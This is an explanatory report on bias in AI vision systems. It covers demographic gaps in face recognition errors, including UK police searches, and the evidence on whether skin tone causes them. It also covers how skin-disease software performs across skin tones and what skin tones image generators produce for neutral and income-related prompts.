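The gaps have persisted even though the software has become much better overall. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of genuine matches missed by the best algorithms in one NIST test fell by two-thirds. Some developers narrowed their demographic gaps from one version to the next, while others' gaps grew. Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that the disparities remained.

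### Why do tiny error rates matter in a database search?

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds harmless, and NIST says some people reacted to its 2019 results by asking why they should care. The answer is that a search compares one face with everyone in the database. For low rates, the expected number of false matches is roughly

$$\text{false matches per search} \approx n \times \text{FMR}$$

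where $n$ is the number of people in the database from the same group as the person in the search photo, and FMR is the false match rate within that group. (False matches between people of different sexes or distant regions are much rarer, so the formula ignores them.)

NIST gives the example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men, a search for a woman who isn't in the database would produce 0.2 false matches on average, and a search for a man who isn't in it would produce 0.008. The search for a woman would produce 25 times as many false matches, even though the database has four times as many men.

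The make-up of the database can also hide or exaggerate differences in an algorithm's error rates between groups. NIST tests search software on a database with 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. In one example, searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. But the database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so the implied gap in the false match rate is about 60-fold. In another example, searches for West African women produced false positives 19 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The database held fewer West African women than Eastern European women, so the implied gap in the false match rate is larger, at about 50-fold.

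Large gaps aren't inevitable. In a third example, no group had more than three times as many false positives as Eastern European women. In 2019, Grother and colleagues had already found several search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives, including one from the French company Idemia. Some search software adjusts its scores according to who else is in the database, instead of just making one comparison after another.

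### The British police database

British police forces search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database to identify people in images from sources such as security cameras and phones. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month, using software from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned a test of that software, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results.

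The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, plus some teenage police cadets. Each person stated their own ethnicity, and nobody measured skin tone. The reference database held about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs. It had about 30,000 images for each sex within each of the three ethnic groups in the test (Asian, Black and White). "Asian" mostly meant people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.

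The team ran 3,513 searches in which the database contained another photo of the person, so the software should have found it. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no photo of the person, so any match was false. When the team set no minimum similarity score, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results with a minimum score.

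| Group | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.75 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | Correct matches at 0.8 | Correct matches at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
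| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, almost one search in ten for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned somebody else. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 5.3% for Asian men, so darker skin is probably not the main cause. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed 13% of Black people who were in the database, 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people. The differences between these three groups were statistically significant.

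The apparent size of the racial gap in false positives depends on the threshold and on whether the gap is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.7, the false positive rate was 4.4 times as high for Black people as for White people, a difference of 39 percentage points. Raising the threshold to 0.8 made false positives rarer for both groups and reduced the difference to 5.5 points, but increased the ratio to about 140.

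The ratio of 140 is also much less certain than it looks. The White rate of 0.04% probably reflects a single false positive in more than 1,600 searches, and the laboratory gives a margin of uncertainty as large as the rate. One more false positive would have roughly halved the ratio. The widely reported figure that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as White women is similarly uncertain. The gap itself is well established, because it also appears at 0.7 and 0.75, where White people had many more false positives.

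Real searches probably have higher error rates than this test, for two reasons. Most of the test photos were sharp, with the face large in the frame, while police often have only a blurred still from a security camera. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the test's, so each search has more chances to find a lookalike, unless the software compensates for size. However, the real database contains far more White men than the balanced one in the test, which should narrow the racial gap by giving White people more lookalikes.

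### Who ends up on the list of suspects?

When a search brings up an innocent person's custody photo, that person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photo. Who is wrongly matched therefore depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. The National Physical Laboratory estimated what would happen if search photos had the same mix of people as arrests in England and Wales. The table covers searches for people who aren't in the database, so every top candidate is wrong.

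| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top candidates, no threshold | Share of top candidates, threshold of 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

The threshold seems to make things worse for Black women, whose share more than doubles. But at 0.7 only 13% of these searches return anyone. In 1,000 searches without a threshold, about 40 would put an innocent Black woman at the top of the list and 470 an innocent White man. With the threshold, the figures fall to about 12 and 38. Everyone is better off, but White men gain most. (The estimate still assumes a database with equal numbers from each group, so it understates how often White men would come up in reality.)

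### Which threshold should police use?

Thresholds were disputed before the British case. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition service on members of Congress, and the software matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80% rather than the 99% that Amazon's instructions recommended for police work. The ACLU replied that a dangerous default was itself a problem.

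*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision a month later. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

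At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a possible match would drop from 14,000 to 3,500. That is a serious loss if most of the missing leads were correct and a benefit if most were wrong, but the reported figures don't separate the two. On the laboratory's good photographs, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But correct matches from poor security camera images also get low scores, so police would have lost more real suspects than the laboratory's figure implies.

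Police defend a low threshold by pointing to human review. A trained operator and then an investigating officer check the candidates, and the Home Office says nobody acts on the software's suggestion alone. The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. However, reviewers see only the candidates the software returns. If it returns more innocent Black women than innocent White men for the same number of searches, more Black women will remain wrongly under suspicion even when the review is equally careful. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

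The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The government's summary says that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. The laboratory measured this rate at 99.0% with a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4% with a threshold of 0.85. If the summary's figure comes from those results, the police threshold is probably about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive gaps are large. The Home Office describes this as bias "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

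### How far has the replacement got?

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia for a national matching service. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) says the National Physical Laboratory found settings at which the algorithm searches accurately with no significant differences between demographic groups, though a test of this size can miss small differences. The result is consistent with NIST's 2019 finding about Idemia.

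The Home Office planned to pilot the new algorithm in early 2026. In March the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from a committee of Parliament to the Home Secretary, concluded from a minister's answers that police outside the pilot were apparently still using the old one. It asked for a timetable for the full switch. It also asked whether police would have to keep to settings without significant bias, because the minister had said only that the new algorithm "can be used" at such settings. That is the right question after what happened in 2024, because a fairer algorithm won't help much if forces can lower its threshold whenever they want more leads.

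### Does skin-disease software work on dark skin?

Skin tone is more directly relevant to software that looks for skin cancer than to face recognition, because the cancer software examines the skin itself. The best-known test is *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022). The team collected 656 photographs of skin conditions from 570 patients at Stanford's clinics, with a laboratory diagnosis for each, and grouped the patients by Fitzpatrick type. They matched patients with the lightest and darkest skin by age, sex and broad type of diagnosis, so that differences in illness would be less likely to explain differences in results.

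They then tested how well three existing programs could tell malignant conditions from benign ones. The scores below give the chance that a program rates a random malignant case as more suspicious than a random benign one. A perfect program would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Program | Types I and II (lightest) | Types V and VI (darkest) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
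| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

On the darkest skin, DeepDerm did no better than guessing. All three programs also performed poorly on light skin, although they had scored around 0.9 in their developers' own tests. Each column includes only about 50 malignant cases, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but all three programs did worse on dark skin than on light skin. When the researchers trained the programs further on some of the new photographs, this gap closed.

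A program that works equally well on all skin can still lead to unequal care, because doctors decide what to do with its advice. *Deep Learning-Aided Decision Support for Diagnosis of Skin Disease Across Skin Tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, who diagnosed 46 diseases from photographs. Without help, dermatologists were right 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%, and both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from an AI system that the researchers designed to be fair across skin tones raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third. But the suggestions helped primary-care doctors more when the patient had light skin, which widened their accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points.

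## Does darker skin itself cause the errors?

Darker skin contributes to some missed matches, mainly when a camera records it with too little light. There is much less evidence that it causes false matches, where the gaps between groups are largest. Face shape, hairstyle, make-up and the photographs used to train the software can differ between groups along with skin tone. These could also explain the gaps, so a gap alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

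### Why do the two errors have different causes?

NIST attributes false negatives largely to poor photographs. Too little light hides detail in dark skin, and too much light washes out fair skin. Cameras that aren't adjusted for very tall or short people also cause false negatives, because they photograph faces at an angle. False positives differ between groups even when the photographs are good. According to NIST, they occur mainly because two people's faces are similar, and their rates differ when an algorithm gives pairs of different people in one group higher similarity scores than pairs in another.

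A small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in false match rates. Suppose pairs of strangers score 0.10 on average in one group and 0.13 in another, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. With a threshold of 0.40, about 1 in 11,000 pairs would match in the first group and 1 in 2,700 in the second, a false match rate about four times as high.

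*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) tested four algorithms on mugshot-style photographs. All four gave higher similarity scores to pairs of photographs of Black people than to pairs of White people, whether the two photographs showed the same person or different people. At a fixed threshold, Black people therefore had more false matches and fewer missed matches. This is hard to explain if the algorithms simply couldn't make out dark faces, because two photographs of the same Black person should then have scored lower.

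The same study supports NIST's view of photo quality. About 48% of the Black people's photographs and 57% of the White people's passed an automated check based on passport standards. When Krishnapriya and colleagues kept only those photographs, this mainly removed low scores for genuine pairs in both groups.

*UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian test in which people declared their own race or colour, also found that missed matches depended on photo quality. On easy and medium photos, the software identified people from every group almost perfectly. On badly degraded ones, it did best on White people, worse on Black and *parda* (mixed-race) people, and worse still on those who called themselves yellow or indigenous, so its accuracy did not follow the order from light to dark skin.

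### Are falsely matched faces darker?

In *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race* (2020), Krishnapriya and colleagues tested whether dark skin itself causes false matches. They used only photographs of African American men, so differences in race or gender couldn't affect the result. If dark skin caused false matches, the most similar pairs of different men should have contained more dark-skinned faces than average pairs.

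The team took one sample of pairs from the middle of the score range and another from just above the score that only 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers exceeded. Krishnapriya and colleagues later wrote that each sample for the ArcFace algorithm had 500 pairs and just under 1,000 different photographs. Three people rated every photograph from I (lightest) to VI (darkest) without knowing which sample it came from.

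The ratings barely differed between the two samples for either ArcFace or an older algorithm. In both samples, V was the most common rating, followed by IV, VI and III. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* also describes a second experiment, which used colour-corrected photographs, six raters and software that computed ITA. Again, the most similar pairs were not noticeably darker.

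The samples were large enough to reveal a strong effect. Suppose half the men had dark skin, and two dark-skinned men were twice as likely to match falsely as any other pair. Dark-skinned faces would then make up 60% of the high-scoring sample and 50% of the middle one. With almost 1,000 photographs in each sample, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four percentage points. (Errors in the ratings would make a real difference look smaller.)

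However, the experiment tested algorithms that are now old, using photographs of men of one racial group from one collection. Almost none of the photographs were rated I or II, so the experiment provides little evidence about the contrast between very light and very dark skin. It also didn't test whether dark skin causes missed matches.

Pairs of men with the same skin tone were more common in the high-scoring sample, but dark skin was not. A shared skin tone, whether light or dark, may have raised the algorithms' estimate of how likely two photographs were to show the same man.

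### When does skin tone affect missed matches?

The best evidence that skin tone matters concerns a different error, the failure to match two photographs of the same person. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, examined 11 commercial systems that photographed volunteers at a US Department of Homeland Security test. They used a controlled photograph with a grey background to estimate how much light each person's skin reflected. Two photographs of the same person received lower similarity scores if that person had darker skin, and skin reflectance predicted the scores better than race did.

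This result is more convincing because errors in measuring skin tone usually make race look like the better predictor. But the cameras seem to have caused much of the effect. Sirotin (2021), a co-author of the study, explains that the team used the same matching system with all 11 camera systems, and that the effect of skin lightness varied with the camera system. If dark skin itself caused the matching system's errors, changing the camera should have made less difference.

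Too much light can put White people at a disadvantage in the same way. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared mugshot-style photographs of Black and White women. Pairs of photographs of the same White woman scored lower on average than pairs of the same Black woman. Many of the White women's photographs were overexposed, with large areas of skin that were almost pure white.

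The team then selected pairs in which the woman's face was almost equally bright in both photographs. This reduced the gap between the two groups' scores by 47%. Keeping only pairs with well-lit faces, judged by how the brightness of their skin pixels varied, reduced it by up to 58%. Scores improved for both groups, but more for White women. A substantial gap remained. Because the pairs came from existing photographs, they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

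### Can lighting cause false matches as well?

*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) found that false matches also increase when both pictures in a pair are very dark or both are very bright. The study divided 127,319 photographs by the average brightness of the skin on the upper face. "Medium" covers the middle 70% of the photographs, while "extreme" means the darkest 5% for Black people and the brightest 5% for White people. The table shows false matches per million comparisons between different people of the same race and sex, for ArcFace and an unnamed commercial algorithm.

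| Group | ArcFace, both medium | ArcFace, both extreme | Commercial, both medium | Commercial, both extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 96 | 255 | 96 | 166 |
| White women | 359 | 1,014 | 528 | 921 |
| Black men | 374 | 462 | 34 | 51 |
| Black women | 3,273 | 5,188 | 263 | 285 |

False matches rose for every group, probably because very dark and very bright pictures lose the differences in brightness that show a face's shape. When both faces have lost that detail, an algorithm has less to tell them apart by. In medium-brightness pictures of Black men, the brightness of the skin typically varied by about 35 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, but in the darkest pictures it varied by only 24.

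When one photo was too dark and the other too bright, the system wrongly matched different people less often. But photos of the same person also scored lower, so the system would miss more true matches.

Lighting doesn't explain most of the racial gap in this test. With ArcFace, even in pictures of medium brightness, Black men had about four times as many false matches as White men, and Black women had nine times as many as White women. With the commercial algorithm, White people had two to three times as many false matches as Black people of the same sex. Both algorithms compared the same photographs, so the direction of the gap depended on the algorithm, not just on the skin in the pictures. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the commercial result, partly because they didn't know what data the company used to develop its product.

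The study's brightness measure also mixes exposure with skin tone. A correctly exposed photograph of dark skin is darker than one of light skin, so the measure could label it underexposed. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase among Black people came from poor lighting and how much came from darker skin.

These results are compatible with the earlier experiment on African American men. In Wu and colleagues' data, both photos were underexposed in about 6% of all pairs of different Black men and about 8% of the pairs ArcFace falsely matched. In samples of 500 pairs, that would be roughly 31 pairs against 38, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Very dark photos can raise the false match rate without accounting for many of the false matches. Cook and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with either study, because it concerns two photos of the same person.

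### Face shape, hair and make-up

False positives occur when an algorithm scores the faces of different people as too similar. People in some groups might look more alike, or the algorithm may have learned features that distinguish White faces well and others poorly. Some Chinese algorithms have low error rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that what an algorithm has learned matters as well as anatomy.

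The most direct tests of face shape compared men with women, not racial groups. The review *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes experiments on the width, height and proportions of faces. Matching men and women on proportions, or on how much face height varied, did not noticeably change the gap in their scores. These measurements are crude, and two faces of the same width and height can still look very different.

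Hair made a clearer difference. In most of the mugshot-style photographs, the face filled 45% to 70% of the cropped picture for men but 25% to 45% for women, partly because women's hair more often covered the sides of the face. When researchers compared men and women with about the same area of face visible, women no longer had more missed matches than men among both Black and White people, but they still had more false matches. Hairstyles vary between racial groups, so they could contribute to racial gaps in errors, but this experiment didn't test that.

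Make-up is harder to assess because it can change both skin tone and the apparent shape of the face. Sirotin reports that in the Homeland Security test, pairs of photographs of the same person scored higher for men than for women when the photographs were taken on different days, but not when they were taken on the same day. Changes in make-up or hair between visits could explain this, whereas the shape of a woman's face would have been the same on both days.

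### Is unbalanced training data to blame?

Developers train face recognition software on many photographs of each person, so that it learns which differences distinguish one person from another. If most of those people are White, the software may learn less about how to tell people of other races apart. NIST names this as one possible cause of the gaps in false positives.

*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) gives some support for this. Researchers trained an algorithm on 7,000 people from each of four groups, then retrained it with some of them removed. The first two rows below differ only in the number of African people, while the last row has half as many White people instead.

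| Training data | White accuracy | Indian accuracy | Asian accuracy | African accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,000 people per group | 96.67% | 94.88% | 94.22% | 93.38% |
| 3,500 African people, chosen at random | 96.08% | 94.28% | 93.82% | 91.92% |
| 3,500 White people, chosen at random | 95.60% | 94.63% | 93.80% | 93.48% |

Removing African people reduced accuracy on African faces, and it mattered which people remained. Two other ways of choosing the 3,500 gave accuracies of 89.95% and 92.78%. But equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy, and the algorithm still did best on White faces when it had trained on half as many White people as people from any other group. The test photographs may have been harder for some groups, or the algorithm may have needed more varied examples and not just more people. (The study calls these results "accuracy per skin tone", although the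 groups are racial.)

Unbalanced training data doesn't always make an algorithm worse at distinguishing Black faces. Krishnapriya and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one algorithm's training data had five or six White people for every Black person. The algorithm still distinguished photos of the same person from photos of different people about equally well for both groups. But similarity scores were higher overall for Black people, so a single threshold gave them more false matches.

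### What do controlled experiments show?

Synthetic faces seem to help separate the effect of skin colour from those of other features, because a researcher can change one feature and leave the rest alone. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, 2020) used them to test software that classifies single faces. Tests on ordinary photographs had suggested bias by gender and skin colour, but the matched synthetic faces instead showed effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair. At least in face analysis, apparent effects of skin colour may therefore come from features that vary with it.

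Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied the idea to face matching. They turned each of 100 starting faces into male and female versions that looked White, Black and East Asian, then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression. Because the faces were synthetic, nine people judged whether each pair showed the same person. Three research algorithms generally made the fewest errors on White faces. But changing a face's apparent race altered skin colour and face shape together, so the results don't separate their effects.

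The largest recent experiment also varied ancestry, not skin tone alone. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested eight algorithms on 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. In simulated security camera pictures, false matches were two to three times as common as average among South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean people, and very rare among Europeans. Correcting for image quality, gender, age and features such as glasses, but not for skin tone, reduced the effect of ancestry on scores for pairs of different people only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations.

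The gaps were negligible on synthetic passport photos, unlike in NIST's tests, but Geradts had removed people whose photos looked too much alike, including 70% of the West African candidates from one image generator and 26% of the Northern European ones. This probably removed many of the pairs that would have matched falsely. On one collection of real, good-quality photographs, the false match rate was still 6 to 19 times as high in the worst group as in the best, depending on the algorithm.

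Geradts' real photographs also give little support to a simple rule that darker skin means more errors. White people had the lowest false match rate in both collections that identified individuals. In one, Asian people had about twice the rate of Black people, but in the other, Black people had a higher rate than Asian people.

Changing only the skin tone of a synthetic face might not settle the question. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tried this with software that rates how attractive a picture is. One program seemed to give synthetic faces higher ratings when their skin was darker, but the effect reversed on real photographs. Only 4 of the study's 12 comparisons met its strict test for a reversal. An experiment on face matching would need to change skin tone without changing identity or face shape, and check the result on real people.

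### What would reduce each error?

Better lighting can prevent missed matches caused by poor exposure. At a passport office or police station, staff can adjust the light for each person, check the picture and take another if detail is missing. Pangelinan and colleagues add that photographs of the same person should have similar lighting. Police can't retake a security camera picture, so they need to know how often the software fails on pictures of that quality.

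Wu and colleagues suggest aiming for a skin brightness of 160 to 205. In their collection, 62% of White men's photographs fell in this range but only 24% of Black men's. Using the same target for everyone could make dark skin look unnaturally light, and under passport standards, photographs should "show skin tones naturally". A shared target may also be unnecessary, because ArcFace distinguished two photographs of the same Black man from photographs of different people almost as well at a brightness of 145 to 185. Preserving facial detail therefore seems a better aim than making every face equally bright.

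Better lighting won't remove false matches that occur in good photographs. One remedy is to raise the threshold until the worst-affected group has an acceptable false match rate, but this causes more missed matches for everyone. Separate thresholds for each group would avoid some of those missed matches, but the operator would have to know which group each person belongs to. Geradts considers this impractical in criminal cases.

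Software can instead adjust each score for how closely a face resembles other people's faces. Geradts tested a method that compares a photograph with 600 reference faces and takes its 100 highest scores. The adjusted score is

$$\frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $s$ is the original score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of those 100 scores. Suppose two photographs each score 0.40 against a suspect, and $\sigma$ is 0.05 for both. If the first has an average of 0.30 against its closest reference faces and the second has 0.20, their adjusted scores are 2 and 4. The first match is weaker evidence because that face resembles many people.

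On real faces degraded to security camera quality, this reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' false match rates from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3. But in a test on real surveillance images, the result wrongly favoured a match for 4% to 7% of pairs of different people. A related method in *DenseFace* (2026) also improved accuracy without using race labels when comparing faces. It relies on a racially balanced set of reference faces, because a face's nearest neighbours usually belong to the same race.

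If training data is the cause, developers need to add more varied photographs of the people their software confuses and check whether this helps. Equal numbers from each group are not enough. A more accurate algorithm is not enough either. In Geradts' test, the algorithm that did best on still pictures from simulated security cameras had the largest differences between ancestry groups on video.

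## What skin tones do image generators produce when none is requested, and what should they produce?

If a prompt asks only for a person, the image generators researchers have tested mostly produce someone with light skin. Prompts that mention poverty produce darker faces. Deciding what the generators should produce instead is harder, because an even mix of skin tones, a mix that matches the population and a mix the user chooses would lead to different pictures.

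### What does "a person" look like?

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four neutral prompts, which specify no race, skin tone or gender: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each generator ran each prompt 400 times, producing 3,200 pictures in total. Face-analysis software then estimated the race of the person in each picture.

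| Apparent race | Gemini | GPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |

The study's finding that over 96% of the people were white therefore describes apparent race, not skin tone. Balestri measured skin tone separately. A program corrected the colours of each picture, using the brightest part of the background as a reference for white, and matched the main colours of the facial skin to the nearest MST shade. GPT's faces averaged about 3.5 on the ten-shade scale for every prompt, while Gemini's averaged between 4.2 and 5.1.

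The two measures rank the generators differently. In 1,600 pictures, the software classed none of Gemini's people as Black and 38 of GPT's, yet Gemini's faces were darker on average. Nearly 90% of GPT's faces matched the two lightest Fitzpatrick colours, while many of Gemini's matched the third or fourth. Gemini's zero is unlikely to be due to chance. If it drew a Black person in one of every 500 pictures on average, it would produce none in 1,600 only about 4% of the time.

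Make-up may explain some of the difference in skin tone. Women made up 94% of the people in Gemini's images but 29% of those in GPT's, and Balestri noticed that the generated women often wore blush, which makes skin measure as darker and redder. The gender of the people GPT produced also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT produced men for 99% of the "human being" prompts and women for 72.5% of the "someone" prompts, so an auditor who tried only one wording could have reported a male or a female default, depending on the wording chosen.

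Most users ask for something more specific than "a person". Mucher and colleagues checked prompts about jobs, places and surnames against the US census. They wrote 50 prompts of each kind, and three generators each produced 100 pictures per prompt, or 45,000 in all. None of the prompts mentioned race, but all three kinds are linked to it. American courts and regulators use the same kinds of clue, known as proxies, to detect discrimination. For example, a bank that refuses mortgages in a mostly Black neighbourhood may be discriminating even if it never asks about race.

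The team measured the mismatch with the total variation distance:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_r |p_r - q_r|$$

Here $p_r$ is the share of pictures that show people of race $r$, and $q_r$ is their share in the census. The distance is the proportion of pictures that would have to show someone of a different race to match the census. It averaged 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. With 100 pictures per prompt, chance would produce a distance of roughly 0.06 even if a generator matched the census perfectly, so chance explains little of these distances.

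Stable Diffusion scored worst partly because it drew many more Asian people in some jobs than the census would predict, including as CEOs and actors. But it also had the darkest and most varied skin tones of the three. Imagen had the lightest and most uniform, and only 172 of its roughly 15,000 pictures showed someone whom the AI classifier called Black. (The figures for Hispanic people are less reliable, because the classifier often disagreed with the researchers about who looked Hispanic, and the researchers often disagreed with each other.)

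### Do prompts about money change skin tone?

Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, compared prompts that differed by one word. They requested ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations, such as an accountant "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Three generators produced 2,515 usable pictures, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, an AI model, rated each face on the MST scale. In the table, "light" means shades 1 to 5.

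| Generator | Average shade, high income | Average shade, low income | Light faces, high income | Light faces, low income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.5 | 5.1 | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.9 | 4.4 | 100% | 83.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.3 | 5.1 | 91.4% | 65.0% |

All three generators gave people from low-income families darker skin than people from high-income families. GPT-5 Image Mini showed the largest shift in both the share of light faces and the average shade. Grok's share of light faces fell more than Gemini's (26 percentage points versus 16), but Gemini's average face darkened by one and a half shades, about twice as much as Grok's. Most of Gemini's low-income faces still counted as light because its high-income faces were so light.

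Occupation can't explain the difference, since each one appeared with both incomes. Maurya and colleagues also tried stricter prompts that asked for a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. These seemed to narrow the gap slightly, but chance could explain the change.

No prompt left out income, so the study can't show whether wealth lightens the faces, poverty darkens them, or both. Balestri tested the same Gemini generator with neutral prompts, and the faces averaged 4.2 to 5.1, about as dark as the low-income faces in Maurya and colleagues' study or darker. That comparison can't settle this, because Balestri matched colours while Maurya and colleagues used an AI rater, and the two methods could give the same face different shades.

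The AI rater is a possible weak point. On the MST-E photographs of real people, GPT-5 mini was off by 0.93 of a shade on average, a smaller error than any of the 60 volunteers made on the same test. But if GPT-5 mini associates poverty with dark skin, shabby clothes in a generated portrait could lead it to choose a darker shade. The study would then attribute the rater's bias to the generator. Also measuring the colour of the skin pixels would have helped rule this out.

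*Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) measured pixels and found a similar pattern. The researchers generated 50 pictures of each of 93 stigmatized identities, including disabilities, diseases, ethnic minorities and criminal records, with three versions of Stable Diffusion. In the newest version, SD XL, people described in the prompt as working class or poor had an average skin lightness (L\*) of 38, compared with 58 for a person with no such description. In the two older versions, the gap was only 5 or 6 points.

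This gap comes from a single prompt, but 20 points is large. Across all 93 stigmatized identities, SD XL's average L\* was less than one point below that for a person with no description, and people with disabilities were slightly lighter than that person. The evidence therefore better supports an association between dark skin and poverty than one between dark skin and stigma in general.

The evidence on occupations is mixed. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) tested 30 occupations and found that over two-thirds of the pictures of doctors and CEOs showed light skin, while lower-status jobs had more dark-skinned people. Mucher and colleagues studied Flux Schnell's occupation pictures, but only the people their classifier labeled Black, and found no statistically significant link between lighter skin and a job's typical earnings. Both results can be right, because a generator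 could draw fewer Black CEOs than Black janitors without giving those CEOs lighter skin.

### Does everyone in an ethnic group get the same skin tone?

People in any ethnic group have a range of skin tones, so a generator that gives them all the same one produces a stereotype. Wilson and colleagues measured how much skin tone varied in generated pictures of seven groups, including Native American, South Asian and Black or African American people. They calculated the average skin colour for each prompt, then how far the skin colour in each picture was from that average, so a higher figure means more variety.

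| Version of Stable Diffusion | Average L\*, no group named | Average L\*, ethnic group named | Variety, no group named | Variety, ethnic group named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1.5 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| v2.1 | 58.1 | 54.8 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| XL | 58.3 | 48.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

According to the study's summary, Stable Diffusion made skin more uniform within racial and ethnic groups than among other people. When the comparison is with a person whose group isn't named, that was true of the two older versions, but the difference was slightly reversed in SD XL. SD XL also made everyone's skin more uniform, which was a larger change. Wilson and colleagues treat colour differences below 5 as hard to see, so many SD XL pictures for a given prompt would appear to have the same skin tone.

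SD XL also depicted Black people with much darker skin than its predecessor did. Their average lightness (L\*) fell from 45.9 to 32.7, while the average for prompts that named no group hardly changed. This increases the representation of dark-skinned Black people but leaves little for those with lighter skin.

Wilson and colleagues define dark skin as an L\* of 60 or less, and multiracial people met that definition in both newer versions. They see this as an example of hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. But the average person with no named group also had an L\* below 60 in both versions, so this is weak evidence of hypodescent.

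A generator can also give people with similar skin similar faces. Mucher and colleagues used face recognition software to compare pictures. Among Imagen's darkest pictures, those with an L\* below 40, the average similarity score was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for pictures between 40 and 55. Imagen produced only 40 pictures that dark, but the other two generators showed the same tendency. The software may account for some of the difference, since face recognition algorithms have often given higher similarity scores to pairs of Black strangers than to pairs of White strangers in real photographs.

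### Where do the defaults come from?

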